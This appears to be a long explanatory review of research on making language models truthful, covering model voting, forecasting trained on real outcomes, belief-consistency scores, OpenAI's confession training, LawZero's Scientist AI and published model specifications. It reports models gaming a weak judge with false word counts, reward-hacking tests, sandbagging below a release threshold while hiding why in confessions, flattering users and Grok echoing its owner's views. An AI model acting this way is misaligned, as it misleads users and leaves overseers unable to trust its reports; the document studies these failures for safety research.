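Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether voting could identify the correct answers to yes-or-no questions about common sense, facts, expert subjects and future events. Five open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, each answered every question 25 times. The researchers combined the answers in five ways, including taking a majority vote, weighting answers by confidence and choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that received more votes than predicted. Some methods helped on particular tests, but none consistently beat a single answer.

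On the expert questions, every model's majority answer was right less than 30% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. The surprisingly popular answer was usually wrong too, and choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. On the other tests, reversing the rule gave results near chance. A signal that usually favours the wrong answer on some subjects can't replace checking the answers, because nobody would know when to reverse it. With only 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind, the exact percentages are uncertain.

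The models' errors were far from independent. In one test, the researchers showed them a string of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. The models were also better at predicting what other models would say than at judging whether an answer was correct.

These findings are compatible with the success of the truth serum on SmolLM3, which already answered most of the trivia correctly. Training stopped users from talking it out of those correct answers. Denisov-Blanch's team needed voting to find answers to questions that the models mostly couldn't answer correctly. The conference version of their paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, proposes treating agreement among models as a possible warning sign that a question needs checking, not as proof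 of the answer.

### Waiting for the result

Forecasts can be rewarded for accuracy even if nobody knows the answer when they are made, because the outcome eventually becomes known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model read headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was based on the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. A later version added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

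On a prediction market, a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and sells for 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Traders profit by correcting prices they think are wrong, so the price is a demanding standard. On 1,265 new questions, where a lower score is better, the best trained model scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market. Its average calibration error was 6.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for o1 and 4.3 for the market. The model still made $52 on stakes of $433 in simulated betting, mostly on questions where the market was unsure, so it had some information that prices didn't reflect.

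In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the questions came from news articles and another language model looked up the outcomes. Training on about 5,000 of these questions improved Qwen3-32B's score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better) and halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat a Qwen model seven times its size.

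Later systems learn to do their own research. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that searched the web before each forecast, and rewarded it based on its final probability. The model in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) periodically summarises its findings and starts afresh from the summary. The table shows Brier scores on Polymarket questions.

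| Study | Questions | Trained model | Best untrained rival | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 265 | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |
| Chai and colleagues | 126 | 0.147 | 0.153 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.134 |

The crowd did best in every row, though scores can't be compared between rows because the questions differ in difficulty. In the second row, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. Afifi and colleagues had chosen questions on which the crowd was undecided, and had hidden the market price from the models. When they showed the price, every model moved towards it and none reliably beat it. Training still reduced the calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 points.

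### Luck, delay and leaked answers

A single outcome is poor evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose an event is 70% likely. Whenever it happens, which is seven times in ten, a forecaster who says 90% gets a better Brier score than one who honestly says 70%. The honest forecaster does better only on average, scoring 0.21 against 0.25 (lower is better).

Rewarding correct predictions can also reward bad reasoning that happened to be lucky. Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live questions and found that attempts with faulty reasoning predicted the outcome about as often as those without it. They therefore trained their model without using outcomes. Another language model scored each stage of the research against written criteria, such as whether the sources were reliable and whether the evidence justified a change in probability. This gives immediate feedback,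 but it again relies on an AI judge, which has its own weaknesses. The results in the table suggest that the judge was good enough here.

A common step in reinforcement learning can also distort the probabilities. DeepSeek's method divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, which is the same step that cancelled out the size of penalties when models were learning to abstain. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division can change which forecast earns the highest reward. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 10%. Their scores are spread about nine times as widely if the event happens as if it doesn't, so the division reduces the rare event's relative influence on training by a factor of nine. Training then pushes the forecasts towards roughly 1%.

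Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39% of forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%. One reply described the chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event as "almost zero", but gave a probability of exactly 0. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%, but some replies became a jumble of English and Chinese. Penalties for gibberish reduced that problem.

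Outcomes can also take months to arrive. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions as they resolve, but most studies use past events and hide everything published after the forecast date. Ye and colleagues had the model forecast each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes using the market price as a stand-in for the true probability. A price is available immediately and depends less on luck than a single outcome does, but using it rewards the model for matching the crowd's forecast even when the crowd is wrong.

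Using past events risks leaking the answer to the model. The model may have read about the event during pretraining, so researchers choose events that happened after its training text ends. Web pages can also leak the answer if they carry the wrong date or gain new paragraphs later. Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed material dated after the forecast, and had another model check the rest for hints.

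Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher collects only settled questions, including whether a minister will resign before the end of next year. That question could be settled before its deadline only if the minister resigned. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions whose original deadline had passed.

Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also requires a public outcome on a known date, such as an election result or a share price. A quarrel with a sister usually has no such outcome.

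### Beliefs that move predictably

Where no outcome will ever arrive, it's still possible to test whether a model's beliefs make sense together. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the rule that nobody should be able to predict which way a rational person's belief will move. If you are 60% sure of something and expect that an hour's reading will leave you 70% sure on average, you already have reason to be 70% sure. In symbols, if $b$ is the belief before reasoning and $\Delta b$ is the change,

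$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \mid b] = 0$$

The Martingale Score is the slope of a line fitted to many pairs of $b$ and $\Delta b$, and it should be zero. A score of 0.1 means a model that starts at 80% moves, on average, six points further upwards than one that starts at 20%. The model is becoming more confident in its initial answer, much as a person with confirmation bias does.

The researchers measured this on forecasts, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and decisions about which scientific papers to accept. Another language model read each piece of reasoning and estimated the belief at its start and end. Positive scores were widespread across models from several companies, and on forecasts they were associated with worse Brier scores. The result is fairly convincing because random errors in estimating the starting belief would push the slope below zero.

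He and colleagues used the score to evaluate models, not to train them. If the score were the only reward, a model could get the best possible score, exactly zero, by never changing its mind. Other consistency tests have the same weakness. For example, a model's probabilities for a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%, and they do if it gives the myth about the seasons a 90% chance of being true and a 10% chance of being false. A model that keeps those probabilities whatever it reads passes both tests and still misleads the parent.

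## Can a developer make truth the stated goal, and who decides what is true?

Consistency tests can't establish what is true, so someone still has to decide. Developers also train products on rewards other than accuracy, and these can outweigh it. OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately, and the nonprofit LawZero wants to build a system that only estimates what is true. Others have proposed outside standards against clear falsehoods. Companies also publish documents promising truthful models, but these promises don't by themselves change what training rewards. All of these proposals work better for settled questions, such as what causes the seasons, than for disputed ones, such as whether to raise the minimum wage.

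### A second answer, scored only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered the user as usual, then received a further message requesting a "confession". The confession had to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affected the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault did not reduce that reward.

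*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning with a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so training favours the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest confession can identify the trick, which the judge can then easily check. Suppose the judge accepts honest confessions 90% of the time, and each reward is worth one point.

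| After cheating, the model | Rewards kept apart | Admission cancels the main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Denies it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Honesty pays only in the middle column. Cheating still earns its half point there, so confessions expose bad behaviour without discouraging it.

OpenAI tested confession training with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and training rewarded such tricks because they often fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This is the best evidence for the method, though a wrong word count is unusually easy to admit.

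Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed could be much higher. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess more than one violation in five. OpenAI says most of these failures came from genuine confusion.

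A later training run made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour on most tests. It did worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In that test, the model was told that a score above 50% would stop its release. In many borderline cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues also concede that a model may confess honestly when asked about something but not disclose problems that nobody thought to ask about.

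The judge has no answer key for confessions either. Suppose it would notice a subtle omission 1% of the time but would mistake an honest account of the same fault for an error 5% of the time. The model would then score better by leaving the fault out, and it would again be predicting what the judge will believe, like the human simulator in the vault. So the method should work best on blatant cheating.

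Some researchers disagree about whether the honest reporter should share parameters with the main model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same parameters that write ordinary answers, so it could make those answers worse. It instead puts the reporter in an add-on that developers turn off while the main model is writing. Barak and colleagues think sharing parameters may help, because the confessing model can draw on internal activity from the original answer that never appeared in its written reasoning.

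Like the Bayesian Truth Serum, confessions can't correct a myth that the model has learned. If the model had learned the correct explanation of the seasons but agreed with the parent anyway, somebody would still have to show her the confession or use it to retrain the model.

### Claims as evidence

Confessions leave the mixed reward for the main answer in place, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea of a "Scientist AI", which considers rival explanations of the data, favours simpler ones, and stays uncertain when several fit. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is now developing it.

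The core is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets 0.05. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the training target as

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor, $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context, $P_0$ is the set of beliefs held before seeing any data, and $D_n$ is the dataset. A perfect Predictor would hold exactly the beliefs that the evidence justifies. It could still be wrong if the evidence was poor.

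A chatbot's pretraining rewards it for repeating a popular myth. If a website said that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, the Predictor's data would record only that the site made this claim on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running code enter the data as facts. Whether distance causes the seasons is a hidden variable that the Predictor has to estimate to explain both the claims and the measurements.

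Suppose the Predictor starts with a 50% probability that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons. If this were true, 90% of pages on the subject would say so, and if it were false, 60% still would, because the myth is popular. Reading one such page raises the probability to 60%. Then the Predictor reads weather records showing that January is summer in Australia and winter in Canada. If those records are 100 times more likely when the distance theory is false than when it is true, the probability drops to about 1.5%. A model that only imitated the pages would still repeat the myth 60% of the time.

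The calculation goes badly wrong if the pages were copied from one another. Counting ten copies as ten independent sources would leave the myth with a 37% probability, even after accounting for the weather records. The Predictor therefore has to infer that the copies share a source. Bengio and colleagues assume it will tend to do so, because shared causes explain the data more compactly, but they say this needs testing.

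Training must also never depend on what the predictions lead to. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Under this rule, developers can't train on thumbs-up clicks or return visits, or even choose the version that proved most accurate after release. They can use later events only as ordinary data for a future training run.

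The 2026 paper's main theorem is about safety, and limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, and $C$ is how much training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but haven't measured either for a real system.

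In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* described the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposed experiments to test them. The paper specifies what the data-sorting step must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. Much of the difficulty lies in that step, because whoever decides which records count as direct measurements also determines what the Predictor takes as given.

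The training data records a moral claim such as "Torture is wrong" as something a person said, and Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the Predictor would find moral truth. People also want advice and explanations, which a probability doesn't provide. A company would need software to turn the probabilities into conversation, and it could still tune what that software mentions, and in what tone, for user approval.

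### Penalising clear falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards that outsiders could enforce, however a company trains its model. Like the InstructGPT researchers, Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty partly because truthfulness is easier to check. They also worry that if honesty is the only test, training could produce a model that believes whatever falsehoods earn a reward.

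No system can be right all the time, so their standard covers only "negligent" falsehoods, which an AI system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. Suppose an AI salesman claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type. Evaluators would first decide how accurate the claim was, using everything known by the time of the evaluation. They would then check whether other AI systems in the same position would have avoided the mistake. This comparison matters because a company judged only by its own model's ability could escape blame by deploying a weak one.

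One version gives each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1, and penalises it only if both the evaluators and a benchmark group of AI systems score it below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the hat claim might get 0.05 from the evaluators and 0.1 from the AI systems, and count as negligent. A medical claim that new research has just overturned might get 0.1 from the evaluators but 0.7 from AI systems without access to that research, so it would not be penalised. An ambiguous statement gets the average score of its interpretations, weighted by the share of listeners who take each one. If 80% of listeners take "Everest is the biggest mountain" to mean the tallest, which is true, and 20% take it to mean the largest by volume, which is false, the score is 0.8.

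Evans and colleagues take seriously the danger of an official judge of truth, citing Orwell's Ministry of Truth. Politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings would then persist as precedents or as training data for AI judges. The proposed safeguards include letting the accused developer present evidence, publishing the reasoning behind rulings, and treating many rulings as provisional. Under their proposal, a model could also make almost any claim with suitable caveats. For example, it could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

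Having several judging bodies makes it harder for one group to capture them all, but easier for it to capture at least one. If each of five bodies has an independent 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%, while the chance that a majority are is under 1%. Having several bodies therefore helps if a majority must agree, but makes things worse if a developer can pick whichever one it likes.

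The proposal also needs evaluators who understand a subject at least as well as the AI they are judging. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that groups of human experts outperformed AI on almost every question. That is no longer a safe assumption, and evaluators who rely on AI for help face the same problems as debate and AI judges.

### Promises and rewards

Elon Musk's company xAI says it wants its chatbot Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking". According to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, the instructions xAI published in May 2025 named "truth-seeking and neutrality" as Grok's core beliefs and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks. It later posted a retrospective attributing them to an instruction about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison noticed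 that xAI's published history of its prompts didn't contain that text.

That month xAI also explained why Grok 4 had been looking up its owner's opinions. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to match the company's view. Willison quotes the explanation and reports that xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. A third-party copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), also includes an instruction to take "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions.

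Another Grok prompt described a "crazy conspiracist", according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. Someone who chooses that character presumably knows it is an act, so Grok's search for Musk's views is better evidence of a gap between xAI's stated aim and Grok's behaviour. These incidents all date from 2025 and may not reflect current versions of Grok. They also don't show how xAI trained it, because a prompt is an instruction, not a training reward.

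OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, are more detailed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adapt its tone to hints in the conversation, but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only if a user or developer explicitly asks it to. OpenAI calls the Spec a target rather than a description of its training, and says its released models don't fully meet it. The clearest example is the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which flattered users even though the Spec already prohibited this, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes.

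In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. OpenAI again said that its models didn't fully reflect the Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

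On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattery. The release notes copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) show that the change reached people on the Free and Go plans, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. The same Spec covered both groups, so a subscriber couldn't have learned from it how much flattery to expect.

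Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and counts deliberately vague answers given to placate people as a breach of honesty. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done, but Claude can say that hindsight brings a clarity the owner didn't have at the time. The honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or a role-play written on request isn't a lie. In practice, this is close to OpenAI's exception for explicit requests.

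Anthropic's alignment researchers say they fine-tune Claude on texts that fit its constitution and on example answers to difficult questions, then use reinforcement learning in varied settings. They report that all three steps reduced misbehaviour in tests unlike the training material. The constitution is therefore more than a public statement, but their account doesn't show how honest answers are scored against pleasing ones. The confession experiment did have a reward for honesty alone, though OpenAI describes it as a small-scale proof of concept.

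### Who writes the answer key?

The main objection to making truth the goal is that many questions are contested or partly about values, and whoever decides the right answers gains influence over everyone who uses the model. Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves changes, which the public can comment on but not vote on. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. That protects users when outside interests control an official body, but leaves Anthropic to judge whether Claude has followed the evidence correctly.

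There are four common replies to the objection. The table applies each of them to a factual question and a contested one.

| Reply | Does distance from the Sun cause the seasons? | Should the government raise the minimum wage? |
|---|---|---|
| Give calibrated answers | "Almost certainly not" | "A rise will probably cost some jobs" |
| Attribute claims | "Astronomers say the tilt causes them" | "One study found job losses and another found none" |
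| Report disagreement | "Experts agree that it doesn't" | "Economists disagree about jobs, and people disagree about fairness" |
| Reward only checkable claims | Covers the whole answer | Covers the current wage and what studies found, but not the recommendation |

Calibration works well for the seasons because there is a settled answer to score against. For the effect on jobs, evaluators might have to use their own estimate. If they think job losses are 60% likely and a model with better evidence reports 40%, the model loses points for giving the better-supported estimate. Evans and colleagues suggest penalising only overconfident claims on such questions, which avoids this problem but also rewards a model for hedging. No probability can settle how much unemployment is worth accepting for higher pay.

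Attribution is more useful on the minimum wage, where a reader can look up the studies. On the seasons, a model can use it to dodge the question. "Many people say the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer" is true but would leave the parent as mistaken as before. The flat-Earth exception has a similar weakness, since a model could tell her, "It seems to me that distance is the cause, though most astronomers disagree." Evans and colleagues consider requiring a model to state the consensus whenever it disagrees, which would help if she took the caveat seriously.

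A developer who wants a model to report disagreement has to decide whose disagreement counts. A model that gave equal space to the Earth's tilt and its distance from the sun as explanations for the seasons would mislead a parent who asked, so it has to report how many experts hold each view. For a question about how a policy affects jobs, a survey of economists can supply those numbers. But a developer who surveyed labour economists might get a different split from one who surveyed business owners, and neither survey would show whether the policy is fair.

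Restricting the reward to checkable claims gives the developer the least power over opinions, and seems the best of the four as a starting point. But the model's recommendation then depends on the other rewards. If users' approval is one of them, the model may learn to tell a restaurant owner that the rise is a bad idea and a waiter that it is overdue. It could also support either view with ten accurate facts that all favour it, and receive the full reward for accuracy each time.

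A developer could test for this by asking the question once as the owner and once as the waiter, as Cheng's team did when it gave models both sides of a quarrel. If the model recommends opposite policies, or mentions the job losses to only one of them, it is tailoring its answer to the user. The test doesn't require anyone to decide what the minimum wage should be. But a model that gave both people the same slanted answer, perhaps one reflecting the views of the company that owns the model, would still pass.
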